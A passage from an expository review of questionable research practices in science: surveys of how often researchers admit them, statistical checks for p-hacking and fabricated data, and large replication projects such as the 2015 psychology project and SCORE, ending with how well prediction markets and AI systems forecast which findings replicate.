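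The most direct challenge comes from Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*. In the original model, every laboratory draws its new hypotheses from the same pool, in which one in ten is true. Stewart and Plotkin let laboratories use theory to choose between two pools, one with a higher proportion of true hypotheses. High effort evolved, and false positives fell to a technical minimum, without any replication. Being able to choose between the pools promoted better science than simply being given the better one. If they are right, publication pressure does the most harm in fields with weak theory, where researchers have little to guide them towards hypotheses that are likely to be true.

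The evidence from real laboratories is inconclusive. In the 44 reviews that Smaldino and McElreath collected, power to detect small effects did not rise over five decades, despite repeated appeals from statisticians. They take this as a sign that selection worked against improvement, and call the evidence persuasive but not conclusive. Power could also have stayed flat for simpler reasons, such as the cost of recruiting participants or a poor understanding of statistics. And the model predicts that methods get steadily worse, whereas power in these reviews was already low in the 1960s and stayed about the same.

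## How common are these practices, and do researchers see them as wrong?

Surveys are the most direct way to find out how often researchers choose among results. In several surveys, about nine in ten researchers admit to at least one questionable research practice, while other studies found a half or one in eight. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the questions.

### What American psychologists admitted

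For the 2012 survey that shaped the modern use of the term, John and her co-authors emailed 5,964 psychologists at major American universities, and 2,155 responded. Respondents reported whether they had ever used each of ten practices and, if so, whether they thought it was defensible. They also estimated what percentage of other psychologists had used each practice, and what percentage of those would admit it.

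People tend to hide what embarrasses them, so John and her co-authors gave one group an incentive to be honest. They promised to donate to a charity of each respondent's choice, and told this group that the donation would depend on how truthful the answers were, as judged by a scoring formula that Prelec had published, known as the Bayesian truth serum. The formula rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents collectively predicted, but it cannot check whether any one answer is true. Suppose 40 percent say they have dropped a failed condition, when the average prediction was 30 percent. A "yes" then earns a bonus and a "no" earns a penalty. People who have done something usually think it is more common than others do, so they should expect the group to underestimate the number of "yes" answers, and therefore expect to score higher by telling the truth. John and her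 co-authors did not explain the formula to respondents but gave them a link to Prelec's article in *Science*, so anyone who did not read it had to trust that lying would reduce the donation.

| Practice | Admitted, no incentive | Admitted, with incentive | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not reporting all outcome measures | 63.4% | 66.5% | 78% |
| Deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance | 55.9% | 58.0% | 72% |
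| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% | 67% |
| Deciding whether to exclude data after seeing the effect on the results | 38.2% | 43.4% | 62% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% | 54% |
| Not reporting all conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% | 42% |
| Rounding down a p-value, such as 0.054 | 22.0% | 23.3% | 39% |
| Stopping early because the desired result had appeared | 15.6% | 22.5% | 36% |
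| Claiming that demographic variables make no difference, without knowing | 3.0% | 4.5% | 13% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% | 9% |

The incentive clearly raised admissions for only two practices, early stopping and HARKing. Admissions of falsification nearly tripled, but so few people admitted it that the increase could be chance. In general, the incentive had more effect on practices that respondents found harder to defend, as one would expect if people had been hiding them.

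The last column is less reliable than the others because it depends partly on respondents' guesses about their colleagues. It is a kind of average of three figures: the admission rate, the respondents' estimate of how many colleagues had done the same, and the admission rate divided by the share of offenders they expected to confess. Only 1.7 percent admitted falsifying data, so the other two figures must have averaged about 20 percent to produce the 9 percent in the table. A Dutch newspaper nevertheless reported that one in ten psychologists falsifies data.

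Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, questioned such guesses. They asked 35 graduate students in the Netherlands to estimate what share of all hypothesis tests each practice affected. That share should be far lower than the share of researchers who have ever engaged in the practice, because most people who have done so do not do it in every test. Yet the students' estimates nearly matched the American admission rates. The students seem to have answered from a vague sense of how common each practice is, regardless of the question.

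### Ever, recently, or how often

Fiedler and Schwarz mainly objected that John and her co-authors had measured prevalence by counting people who had ever engaged in a practice, which does not show how often they did it. Fiedler and Schwarz surveyed 1,138 members of the German Psychological Association, asking whether they had ever engaged in each practice and, if so, in what percentage of their published findings. Multiplying the two gives the share of findings affected. For example, 47 percent said they had presented an unexpected finding as predicted, but this affected only about 10 percent of findings. For rounding down p-values, the figures were 22 percent and 3.9 percent. Across all ten practices, the share of people was about five times the share of findings.

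Fiedler and Schwarz also thought that some of the original questions would implicate researchers who had done nothing wrong. Hardly anyone reports every measure, since a study may include minor checks that editors don't want to print. So they changed seven of the ten items, asking for example about failing to report all measures "relevant for a finding". German admission rates were lower than American ones on both the changed and the unchanged items, so the wording cannot fully explain the difference. They declined to guess whether the rest came from the country or the procedure.

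John and her co-authors found signs that a yes-or-no question can also miss people who have used a practice. They gave 133 people at a conference a list of 25 practices. Those who could answer only yes or no admitted to 3.8 on average, while those who could choose "once or twice", "occasionally" or "frequently" admitted to 6.0. About two thirds of the admissions on the longer scale were "once or twice". Some people who have used a practice once apparently answer "no" when the only alternative is "yes".

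The share of findings affected by a practice is more useful to readers of the literature, while the share of people who have used it is more useful for judging whether it has become normal. Fiedler and Schwarz's figures still don't show how many findings are sound. If ten practices each affected 5 percent of findings, the share affected by at least one could be anywhere from 5 to 50 percent, depending on how much they overlapped. Asking about published findings also works poorly for selective reporting, which consists partly of leaving studies unpublished.

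Later surveys asked about shorter periods and more fields. For *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (2022), Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues invited academics from every field in the Netherlands, and 6,813 completed the questionnaire. It asked how often they had engaged in 11 practices over the previous three years, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always), and the researchers counted answers of 5 or more as frequent. By that measure, 51.3 percent of respondents reported frequently engaging in at least one practice. The most common was not submitting valid negative studies for publication, at 17.5 percent, followed by saying too little about a study's flaws, at 17 percent. Poor supervision of junior colleagues and poor note-taking were close behind, though neither involves choosing among results.

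Gopalakrishna and colleagues used a method called randomized response to estimate rates of 4.3 percent for fabrication and 4.2 percent for falsification, higher than in earlier surveys. In a typical version of the method, each respondent privately rolls a die, answers "yes" on a one and "no" on a six, and otherwise tells the truth. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission, but researchers can estimate how many respondents have fabricated data. If nobody has, 16.7 percent will answer "yes", and if 4 percent have, 19.3 percent will. Because the difference is so small, a few people who misunderstand the instructions can noticeably change the estimate.

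The widest recent comparison of countries is *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?* (2024), by Schneider, Allum and colleagues. Late in 2018 they surveyed 3,402 researchers in Denmark and 1,307 in Austria, Britain, Croatia and the United States, showing each person nine practices from a list of 25. Nine in ten reported using at least one in recent publications. In Denmark, 38 percent admitted to undisclosed p-hacking, and 47 percent of those asked about HARKing in quantitative studies admitted to it. The figures for the other countries were similar, at 43 and 49 percent. The most common practices involved citation, such as citing one's own work too often (64 percent in Denmark) and citing papers without reading them (59 percent).

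Like Fiedler and Schwarz, Schneider and colleagues multiplied the share of researchers who admitted to a practice by how often they used it, and the resulting estimates were about a third of the admission rates. They measured frequency on a scale from 0 (no recent publications) to 6 (all of them) and converted it to percentages, so the lowest answer above zero counted as 17 percent of someone's papers. A researcher who had done something in one paper out of 50 had to choose between "never" and a figure more than eight times too high.

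In *Questionable research practices among Italian research psychologists* (2017), Agnoli, Wicherts and colleagues repeated the American survey in Italy and got similar results. In the newest survey, *The 'shades of grey' in research integrity* (2026), Entradas, Feng and Sousa surveyed 1,573 researchers at Portuguese universities between November 2023 and February 2024. The researchers admitted to an average of four of 12 practices, most often listing authors who had contributed too little.

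| Survey | Respondents | Period | Practices | Admitted at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John, Loewenstein and Prelec | US psychologists | Whole career | 10, mostly about selecting results | 94% with the incentive, 91% without |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Italian psychologists | Whole career | The same 10 | 88% |
| Schneider and colleagues | All fields, five countries | Recent publications | 9 each, from a list of 25 | About 90% |
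| Entradas and colleagues | All fields, Portugal | No limit given | 12, mostly about citation, authorship and ethics | 91% |
| Gopalakrishna and colleagues | All fields, the Netherlands | Last three years, frequent use only | 11, including supervision and record-keeping | 51% |

A 2021 meta-analysis by Yu Xie and colleagues pooled 42 studies from many disciplines and found that 12.5 percent of researchers admitted to at least one QRP and 2.9 percent to misconduct. The 12.5 percent figure is far below every entry in the table, probably because the pooled surveys asked about different practices over different periods. An average across such different questions has no clear meaning and is a poor guide to how many researchers p-hack.

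The names used for practices also affect the answers. Daniele Fanelli's 2009 meta-analysis, *How many scientists fabricate and falsify research?*, found lower rates in surveys that used the words "fabrication" or "falsification". In all these surveys, most people invited did not respond. Only 4 percent of those invited outside Denmark completed Schneider and colleagues' questionnaire. People who p-hack may be less likely to answer, or people who worry about p-hacking may be more likely to, and the surveys cannot show which effect is larger.

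### Do researchers think they are doing wrong?

In the American survey, psychologists who admitted to a practice usually defended it. They rated their own conduct 1.70 on average, on a scale where 0 meant indefensible, 1 possibly defensible and 2 defensible. John and her co-authors later asked 504 of the same group to rate all ten practices in general, whether or not they had engaged in them, and the average in most subfields was between 0.5 and 0.75. The second list included falsification, which almost nobody defends, but that accounts for only a small part of the drop. Psychologists seem to judge a practice more leniently when they are thinking of a particular time they did it themselves.

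Some researchers had good reasons for leaving out measures. When two measures of the same thing give the same result, a researcher loses little by reporting only one. Others said they had dropped measures that contradicted the hypothesis because this made the paper more coherent and more likely to be published. They called this defensible too, although it is a plain case of selecting results.

Entradas and colleagues found that their Portuguese respondents most often admitted to the practices they considered least serious. How seriously respondents took the practices predicted how many they admitted to much better than age, gender, seniority, field or number of publications did. The three practices they took least seriously were developing hypotheses after seeing the results, citing papers only because they were well known, and including undeserving authors. Even the lowest-rated practice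 averaged 2.8 on a four-point scale where 3 meant "serious".

This pattern may arise because people avoid what they think is wrong, or because they do it and don't admit it. The effect of the truth-telling incentive suggests that at least some people don't admit it. Entradas and colleagues add that they asked both questions in the same survey, so some people may have adjusted their answers to look consistent.

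Schneider and colleagues' respondents also thought that these practices were, on average, almost four times as common in their field as in their own papers. The gap was smallest for practices such as treating a non-significant result as proof of no effect, and largest, at nine or ten times, for plagiarising unpublished ideas. Schneider and colleagues suggest that a small gap indicates a practice researchers find socially acceptable.

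Most researchers who drop a failed outcome probably don't think they are deceiving anyone, which supports Nagy and colleagues' decision to leave intent out of their definition. But a survey can't show whether the justification came before or after the act, and someone who wanted a publishable result may sincerely remember having a methodological reason. A "yes" also doesn't reveal the motive, since a psychologist who dropped a duplicate measure and one who dropped an awkward result would give the same answer. Surveys also miss the researchers in Gelman and Loken's "garden of forking paths", who would honestly answer "no" to every question about running several tests.

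### Test statistics that pile up at the threshold

Published results offer evidence that does not depend on researchers honestly reporting what they did. Many tests divide an estimate by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, and a ratio above 1.96 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. Nothing in nature would cause a jump at 1.96, so if researchers and journals ignored the threshold, a graph of how often each ratio occurs across thousands of results would be smooth there.

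For a 2016 article, Abel Brodeur and three co-authors collected 50,000 tests from three leading economics journals and found too few p-values between 0.10 and 0.25 and too many just below 0.05. They argued that journals' preference for stronger results could not fully explain this pattern, because a steady preference would thin out the weak results without producing a dip followed by a hump. They attributed the excess to researchers choosing analyses that gave significant results, and estimated that this accounted for 10 to 20 percent of the marginally significant tests.

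Their argument assumes that journals' preferences rise smoothly with statistical significance. Editors who treat 0.05 as a strict cutoff would also cause a pile-up. In 2023, Brodeur and other colleagues reported that manuscripts already showed the pile-up when first submitted to the *Journal of Human Resources*, so editors and referees cannot be the only cause. Researchers may have adjusted their analyses or never written up their non-significant studies, and either would produce much the same graph.

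Rounding can produce false bunching just past the significance threshold. If an article prints an estimate of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01, their ratio appears to be 2, just past the threshold, but the unrounded ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 5. In 2020 Brodeur, Nikolai Cook and Anthony Heyes reported bunching in 21,000 tests from 25 economics journals, especially in two methods for estimating cause and effect without an experiment, difference-in-differences and instrumental variables. When Sebastian Kranz and Peter Pütz corrected for rounding in 2022, the evidence of bunching at the 0.05 threshold disappeared for difference-in-differences but remained for instrumental variables.

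### The shape of significant p-values

Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons introduced another approach, p-curve analysis, in 2014. It ignores non-significant results, which may be missing anyway, and looks at how the significant p-values are spread between 0 and 0.05. If there is no real effect and each researcher runs one planned test, every p-value is equally likely, so a fifth of the significant ones fall in each interval of 0.01. If there is a real effect, very small p-values are more common. A cluster of p-values just under 0.05 suggests that researchers kept adjusting the analysis until the result was barely significant.

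| Source of the significant results | Share with p below 0.01 | Share with p from 0.04 to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Real effect, 80% power | 74% | 3% |
| Real effect, power of one in three | 44% | 10% |
| No effect, one planned test | 20% | 20% |
| No effect, smallest p-value of ten independent tests | 24% | 16% |

The last row shows a weakness of the method. A researcher who tests ten unrelated outcomes of a useless treatment and reports the smallest p-value has a false-positive rate of 40 percent, but her results do not cluster near 0.05. They even look slightly better than those of someone who ran one honest test. In 2016, Dorothy Bishop and Paul Thompson showed with simulations that a cluster appears when the outcomes are correlated but not when they are independent, and warned that its absence does not rule out p-hacking. Optional stopping is easier to detect because a researcher who stops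 as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05 usually ends up just below it.

Real effects can also make p-hacking hard to detect, because well-powered studies produce so many tiny p-values that a few p-hacked ones don't stand out. In a theoretical study, Graham Elliott, Nikolay Kudrin and Kaspar Wüthrich concluded that the power of tests for p-hacking depends heavily on how researchers p-hack and on how large the true effects are. A p-curve is therefore better at showing that a group of findings contains some evidence of real effects than at measuring how much p-hacking went into it. A clear pile-up of p-values just below the significance threshold is evidence of p-hacking if rounding can be ruled out, but a smooth curve is much weaker evidence of good practice.

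### Checks for invented data

Methods for detecting fabrication look for numbers that real data could not, or almost never would, produce. Nick Brown and James Heathers published the simplest of these in 2017. In the tea experiment, 20 students each recall a whole number of words, so the average must be a multiple of 0.05, and a reported average of 17.03 is impossible. Of the 71 psychology articles Brown and Heathers could test, 36 contained at least one impossible average. They requested the data behind 21 articles, obtained nine sets, and confirmed at least one reporting error in each case. Most such errors are probably slips, so an impossible average is a reason to ask for the data but proves little by itself. The test also needs small samples, because with more than 100 people every average rounded to two decimals is possible.

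Other checks work because people who invent data tend to underestimate how much results vary by chance. If the tea drinkers and water drinkers have a true standard deviation of 4 words, the standard deviations of two groups of 20 will, more often than not, differ by at least half a word. A series of experiments in which they always match is suspicious. Simonsohn used such patterns to raise doubts about two psychologists, Dirk Smeesters and Lawrence Sanna, both of whom resigned in 2012. In medicine, the anaesthetist John Carlisle checks whether the groups in randomised trials are too similar or too different before treatment. One trial he flagged, a large Spanish study of the Mediterranean diet, turned out to have mistakes in how some sites had assigned participants. The article was retracted in 2018 and a corrected version was published.

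These checks work much better with raw data. Carlisle examined 526 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* between 2017 and 2020. He judged that 44 percent of the trials with individual patient data contained false data, against 2 percent of those with only summary figures. The journal requested some of the patient data because it already had doubts, which explains part of the gap but probably not all of it, since copied rows and repeated sequences show up only in the raw data.

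Selective reporting passes all of these checks. The tea psychologist who reports one memory test out of four publishes a possible average, a realistic spread and a correct p-value, because the data came from real students. An outsider who has only her article has almost no way to detect the selection. If she had published five small studies, each with a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect, and all five were significant, the outsider could calculate that the probability of this was about 0.4 percent. This would suggest that results were either missing or invented, but it wouldn't show which.

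During the investigation of his work, Smeesters admitted leaving out participants when doing so improved his results, said that many in his field did the same, and denied inventing anything. He could not produce the original data, so nobody could check his account.

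## What did large replication projects find, and how much do questionable practices explain?

Readers can seldom detect selective reporting from a published article, but another team can repeat the study and check whether the finding replicates. Since 2015, several large collaborations have done this for hundreds of findings, mostly in psychology and the social sciences, and about half replicated. Questionable research practices are one explanation for the failures, but some findings from honest research would also fail to replicate, and researchers disagree about how many.

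### From psychology to cancer biology

The Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, published the first large test in 2015. They repeated 100 studies that three leading psychology journals had published in 2008. Of the 97 originals with a statistically significant result, 36 percent gave a significant result in the same direction when repeated. The rate was 50 percent in cognitive psychology, which studies processes such as memory and attention, and 25 percent in social psychology. The teams chose sample sizes that gave 92 percent power on average to detect the published effects, so about 89 of the 97 replications should have succeeded if those effects had been accurate.

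Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 economics experiments. Their 2018 paper, *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments*, repeated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, using samples about five times the original size. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, by Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, repeated 26 experiments with online participants.

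| Findings repeated | Significant again, same direction | Average effect compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 97 psychology studies | 36% | About half |
| 18 economics experiments | 61% | About two thirds |
| 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* | 62% | About half |
| 26 online experiments | 54% | 45% |

Replication in cancer biology was no more successful. Researchers planned to repeat 193 laboratory experiments from 53 papers but finished only 50 from 23 papers, partly because the original articles left out details they needed. The New York Times (2026) reported that fewer than half of the results were replicated, and the typical effect was 85 percent smaller than the original.

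### The SCORE replications

The largest project so far was part of the Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE) programme. The US defence research agency DARPA funded the programme from 2019, hoping computers could learn to rate the credibility of research. Some SCORE teams reanalysed the original data, and others collected or found new data.

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) reported the replications in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. The programme had randomly drawn 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 from 62 journals in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. Of these, 1,500 were eligible for replication, and teams finished work on 164. A paper was replicated only if a team with the right expertise, time and money took it on, so the 164 are not a random sample, and psychology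 is over-represented. Every claim tested was originally reported as a positive result.

Each team wrote a plan, which an independent editor sent out for review, including to an original author if one agreed. The team then registered the plan publicly before starting. The teams collected new data for 98 papers and relied on existing data that the original study had not used for the other 66.

Replications of 274 claims produced a significant result with the original pattern for 151 of them (55.1 percent). Some papers contributed several claims, and when each paper counts equally the rate is 49.3 percent. In 24 cases the new result was significant but showed a different pattern.

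The effects were also smaller in the replications. Tyner and colleagues converted them to correlations, which run from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one, and the median fell from 0.25 to 0.10. In the peppermint tea experiment, that would be like a published difference of about two words shrinking to 0.8 words.

These replications were much larger than those of 2015, with a median power of 99.6 percent to detect the original effect. That figure overstates their power if the published effects were inflated. But the median replication had 545 observations, enough to detect a correlation of 0.125, half the median original effect, more than 80 percent of the time. Small samples can therefore explain only some of the failures.

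Replication success rates ranged from 42.5 percent in economics to 63.1 percent in education, but education had only 13 papers and the differences between fields could easily be chance. Replications with new data succeeded about as often as those with existing data, but their effects shrank much more. The median effect fell from 0.28 to 0.11 with new data and from 0.13 to 0.10 with existing data.

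### Why thirteen criteria gave thirteen answers

Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria for replication success, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 percent depending on the criterion. The tea experiment shows how the same pair of studies can pass one criterion and fail another.

The original study tested 20 students per group and found a gap of three words. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true gaps that fit the data, was 0.4 to 5.6 words. Suppose a second laboratory tests 200 students per group and finds a gap of one word, with an interval of 0.2 to 1.8 words and a p-value of about 0.01.

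| Criterion | Tea replication | SCORE papers that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The two studies pooled together give a significant effect | Pass | 74.8% |
| The new effect is not clearly too small for the original study to have had a fair chance of detecting | Fail | 69% |
| The new effect lies in the range expected given the size of both studies | Pass | 51% |
| The new effect is significant and in the same direction | Pass | 49.3% |
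| The new effect lies inside the original's interval | Pass | 39% |
| The original effect lies inside the new interval | Fail | 28.6% |

Pooling gives the highest rate because it counts the original result again, and every original was positive. The criterion in the last row is the strictest because it treats any clear difference in size as a failure, even when the new effect is larger. It also penalises replications with larger samples, because their narrower intervals are more likely to exclude an exaggerated original effect.

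The rates are also not strictly comparable, because some criteria could be applied to only about two thirds of the papers. The researchers' own judgments of whether a finding had replicated almost always followed statistical significance. Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues (2026), in *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence*, prefer to compare effect sizes when measuring a whole field, because the result does not depend directly on the power of the replications. Comparing effect sizes is also better for studying QRPs, which can inflate real effects as well as create false ones.

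### Exaggeration and low power

Even without questionable research practices, statistically significant results overstate real effects on average, so a second measurement tends to be smaller. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Replications with sample sizes based on the published effect are therefore often too small to detect the real effect reliably.

At the extreme, exaggerated effect sizes could account for all the failed replications. Medical Xpress (2024) reported the argument that a 36 percent success rate is possible even if all the original findings were true. This would happen if the true effects were a little under half their published size, because the replications would then have had 36 percent power instead of the planned 92 percent. The average effect in the 2015 replications was about half the original. The success rate alone is therefore not enough to tell whether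 the original findings were mostly false or were real but exaggerated.

A better test is to predict the replication rate from the original studies alone, using a model that contains no QRPs, and compare it with the observed rate. Vu (2022), in *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Publication Bias?*, did this for two of the projects. His model predicted that 60 percent of the economics experiments would replicate, and 61 percent did. For psychology it predicted 54 percent, but 36 percent did. Exaggeration and the way researchers calculate sample sizes thus explained the whole shortfall in economics and about two thirds of it in psychology. The remaining 18 percentage points in psychology could come from p-hacking, differences between the original studies and the replications, or other causes the model leaves out.

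### Unpublished results

Vu argues that the suppression of null results cannot lower the replication rate, although many people blame failed replications on publication bias. In Vu's example, many teams test a drug with a true effect of 2.5 standard errors. The average published effect is 2.50 if journals publish everything, 2.99 if they publish only significant results, and 1.87 if they favour non-significant ones. But the replication rate counts only the significant originals, which are the same in all three cases. They average 2.99, and replications designed for 90 percent power succeed 77 percent of the time.

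Publication bias still does harm, since in the second world a reader who averages all the published studies overestimates the drug's effect by a fifth. Researchers can detect the bias by comparing such averages with large replications that are published whatever they find. Amanda Kvarven and two co-authors did this in 2020 for 15 psychological effects and found that the averages from published studies were almost three times as large as the replication results. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) also describes the discrepancy as consistent in direction, which sampling error alone would not produce. The comparison cannot separate the effect of unpublished studies from that of p-hacking, because both raise the average.

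Vu acknowledges that publication bias may still lower the replication rate indirectly, by encouraging QRPs. If journals reject null results, researchers have a reason to keep analysing until they find something significant.

### Different settings and faulty replications

A replication can also fail because it was not a fair test. Daniel Gilbert, Gary King, Stephen Pettigrew and Timothy Wilson raised this objection to the 2015 project in 2016. One original study had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while its replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. Gilbert and his co-authors also pointed out that replications succeeded about 60 percent of the time when the original authors had endorsed the plan, and 15 percent of the time otherwise. They argued that, after allowing for such differences and for chance, the true replication rate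 might be "statistically indistinguishable from 100%". *The statistical significance filter leads to overconfident expectations of replicability* (2017) attributes this claim partly to a failure to appreciate how low statistical power usually is.

Members of the Open Science Collaboration replied that the calculation relied on statistical misconceptions and a selective reading of correlations. For example, original authors who privately doubted their finding may have been less willing to endorse a plan to test it. Charles Ebersole and colleagues later settled much of the dispute by experiment. They took ten of the 2015 replications whose plans the original authors had criticised, had experts revise the plans, and ran both versions in several laboratories. The revisions made almost no difference. The median correlation was 0.05 with the revised plans and 0.04 with the old ones, compared with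 0.37 in the original studies.

In 2018 Richard Klein and colleagues repeated 28 well-known psychology experiments on 125 samples of people from 36 countries. About half of the findings replicated, and those that failed mostly failed everywhere. The results varied fairly little between samples, which is evidence that the findings did not depend strongly on place and culture. Jay Van Bavel and colleagues had found that the 2015 studies were less likely to replicate if their topics depended on time, culture or place. Yoel Inbar replied that this mostly reflected the difference between social and cognitive psychology, and that the pattern was not evident within either field.

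Setting matters in some cases. Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist who writes the blog Replication Index, examined 36 original studies from the 2015 and SCORE projects that had very strong statistical evidence. Replications succeeded for 21 of the 24 studies that were closely matched and 6 of the 12 that were not. One failure concerned plumbers who chose business names beginning with "A" to come first in the phone book, but by 2020 customers were using Google. The sample is small, and Schimmack had two language models rate the closeness of each match by reading the replication reports, which may have revealed the outcomes.

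Schimmack also points to a weakness in the claim that replications fail because their context differs from that of the original study. If small changes of setting could make an effect vanish, original researchers should have seen many failures too, but psychology journals have long reported success rates above 90 percent.

### What is left for questionable practices

QRPs are difficult to isolate because they leave few distinctive traces. In the 2015 project, 63 percent of original results with a p-value below 0.001 replicated, but only 2 of the 11 with a p-value above 0.04 did. P-hacking could explain this pattern because it can leave results just under 0.05, but honest studies with low power produce the same pattern. Using a model without any p-hacking, Vu and Faridani (2026) estimate in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* that a psychology result with a p-value of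 exactly 0.05 has a 22 percent chance of replicating in a study of the same size.

They tested the model on 70 findings from the psychology, economics and social science projects, and its forecasts were about as accurate as those of experts betting on the outcomes. They conclude that p-hacking and publication bias are not needed to explain low replication rates. They also argue that nudging a p-value from 0.06 to 0.049 hardly matters, because results at the two values are about equally likely to replicate.

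This evidence is weaker for psychology than it first appears. The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. In psychology the model scored 0.243, barely better than the 0.25 that comes from forecasting "50 percent" for every study. The argument about nudging also covers only the mildest form of p-hacking. A researcher who tries dozens of analyses can turn a p-value of 0.40 into 0.04, and a result that started at 0.40 is much less likely to replicate. Finally, the model's estimate that true effects are small rests partly on the abundance of barely significant results. P-hacking produces such results too, so the model may overstate the role of low power by counting some of the effects of p-hacking as its own.

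In 2020 Schimmack argued that QRPs accounted for the 25 percent replication rate in social psychology. He had used z-curve, a method that estimates how often exact replications would succeed, based on how far published results exceed the significance threshold. It gave an expected replication rate of 20 to 45 percent for the field. But the method corrects for selection of significant results in general and cannot show whether researchers p-hacked or left studies unpublished.

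In 2026 he applied it to 222 original studies from the 2015 and SCORE projects. It predicted that 68 percent would replicate, but about 42 percent did, even though many replications had larger samples than the originals. He attributes the gap to effects that were truly smaller in the new studies. Undisclosed choices that made the original results look stronger might also contribute.

He estimates that at most 6 percent of the original findings were false positives. He starts from his estimate that 48 of every 100 tests, including unpublished ones, were significant. False positives are most numerous if the tests detected every real effect, so that all 52 failures came from treatments that do nothing. Since 5 percent of tests of such treatments are significant by chance, 52 failures imply about 55 tests and three false positives, or 6 percent of the 48 significant results. The figure of 48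 is an extrapolation to studies that nobody can see, and at the low end of its margin of error, the bound rises to 26 percent. Camerer and his co-authors estimated that about a third of the 21 findings from *Nature* and *Science* were false, and that the true effects averaged 71 percent of their published size.

The evidence gives no reliable figure for the share of replication failures due to QRPs. In experimental economics, QRPs may not be needed to explain the shortfall in replications. In psychology, they could explain up to about a third of it if Vu's model is right, and possibly more if some of the shortfall the model attributes to low power is due to p-hacking. On current evidence, low power and exaggerated effect sizes explain more of the shortfall than QRPs do in both fields.

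### Long shots and replication rates

The philosopher Alexander Bird has argued that a low replication rate may mean only that a field tests many hypotheses that are unlikely to be true. In Ioannidis's calculation, for example, an honest field with 100 true hypotheses in 1,000 got 80 true positives and 45 false ones. If other teams repeated all 125 studies with 80 percent power, about 65 would succeed, or 52 percent. The field that p-hacks, with 500 true hypotheses in 1,000 and a 30 percent false-positive rate, got 400 true positives and 150 false ones. About 59 percent of those would replicate, a higher rate than the honest field's.

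Replication rates are therefore not a valid way to rank fields by research conduct. Ulrich and Miller point out that p-hacking also helps researchers detect real effects, which is another reason not to rank fields this way.

But unlikely hypotheses cannot be the whole explanation. In the honest field only 12.5 percent of tests are significant, whereas the SCORE team found that about 90 percent of claims in a sample of 200 papers were (2,747 of 3,066). If most hypotheses are unlikely to be true, researchers or journals must be hiding a very large number of failures. If they are not, most of the hypotheses must be true, and the base rate no longer explains why half the findings fail to replicate.

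In 2018, Brent Wilson and John Wixted tried to measure the base rate by counting replications that pointed the opposite way from the original. They reasoned that a false positive will reverse half the time and a real effect will not. Schimmack objects on Replication Index that small real effects also reverse when studies have low power, so the method exaggerates the number of false positives. Nobody knows what replication rate good practice would produce, and a journal has retracted the 2023 study that claimed to show a very high one.

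A single failed replication should change a reader's mind more when the replication had high power. Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues cite an estimate from the 2015 project in which a typical hypothesis had a 56 percent chance of being true after the original study, 98 percent after a successful replication and 6 percent after a failed one. For an economics result with a p-value of 0.05, Vu and Faridani calculate a 16 percent chance that the effect is close to zero. That chance falls to 2 percent after a successful replication and rises only to 21 percent after a failed one. They assume a replication no larger than the original, which would often miss a real effect. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect half the published size, a team repeating a barely significant study needs about ten times the original sample.

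### Can anyone predict which findings will fail?

If readers could tell which findings would not replicate, they could discount them without waiting for a new study. SCORE collected predictions about replication through two projects. In Replication Markets, participants traded assets whose value depended on whether a finding replicated, and the organisers treated the price as the probability that it would replicate. In repliCATS, small groups discussed each claim before giving their estimates, which the organisers combined. Together the projects covered about 3,000 papers.

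*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares the forecasts with 37 replications. The markets classified 73 percent correctly and repliCATS 68 percent, while guessing would get about half right. Given one finding that replicated and one that did not, either method would rate the one that replicated higher about 76 percent of the time. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives figures of 76 and 78 percent, which come from the best-performing measure for each method.

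Forecasters are most accurate about the studies they consider most or least likely to replicate. In the project on online experiments, traders priced 41 studies, and the researchers repeated the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random. Of the top 12, 83 percent replicated, compared with 33 percent of the bottom 12. Members of the public show a similar pattern. *Preprint*, a Bayesian Spectacles blog post by the researchers who ran the study, reports that none of the four findings that most people expected to fail replicated. The public was divided on 13 others, five of which replicated.

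Forecasters also tend to be too optimistic about replication, by about ten percentage points in the data that *Replication Markets in the Social and Behavioural Sciences* describes. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and outcomes, with a margin of error from 0.07 to 0.69, and concluded that running the replication is far more informative than asking people to predict it.

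Computers have done worse at predicting replicability. SCORE funded three artificial intelligence systems, and Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that none could tell replicable claims from the rest. The systems had learned to predict the judgements of human experts. In a public contest, none of the ten teams in the first round beat the Brier score of 0.25 that an uninformed forecaster would get, but in the second round each of the 15 teams had at least one model that did (Center for Open Science, *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, found that markets combining people and bots mostly matched or beat markets of bots alone.

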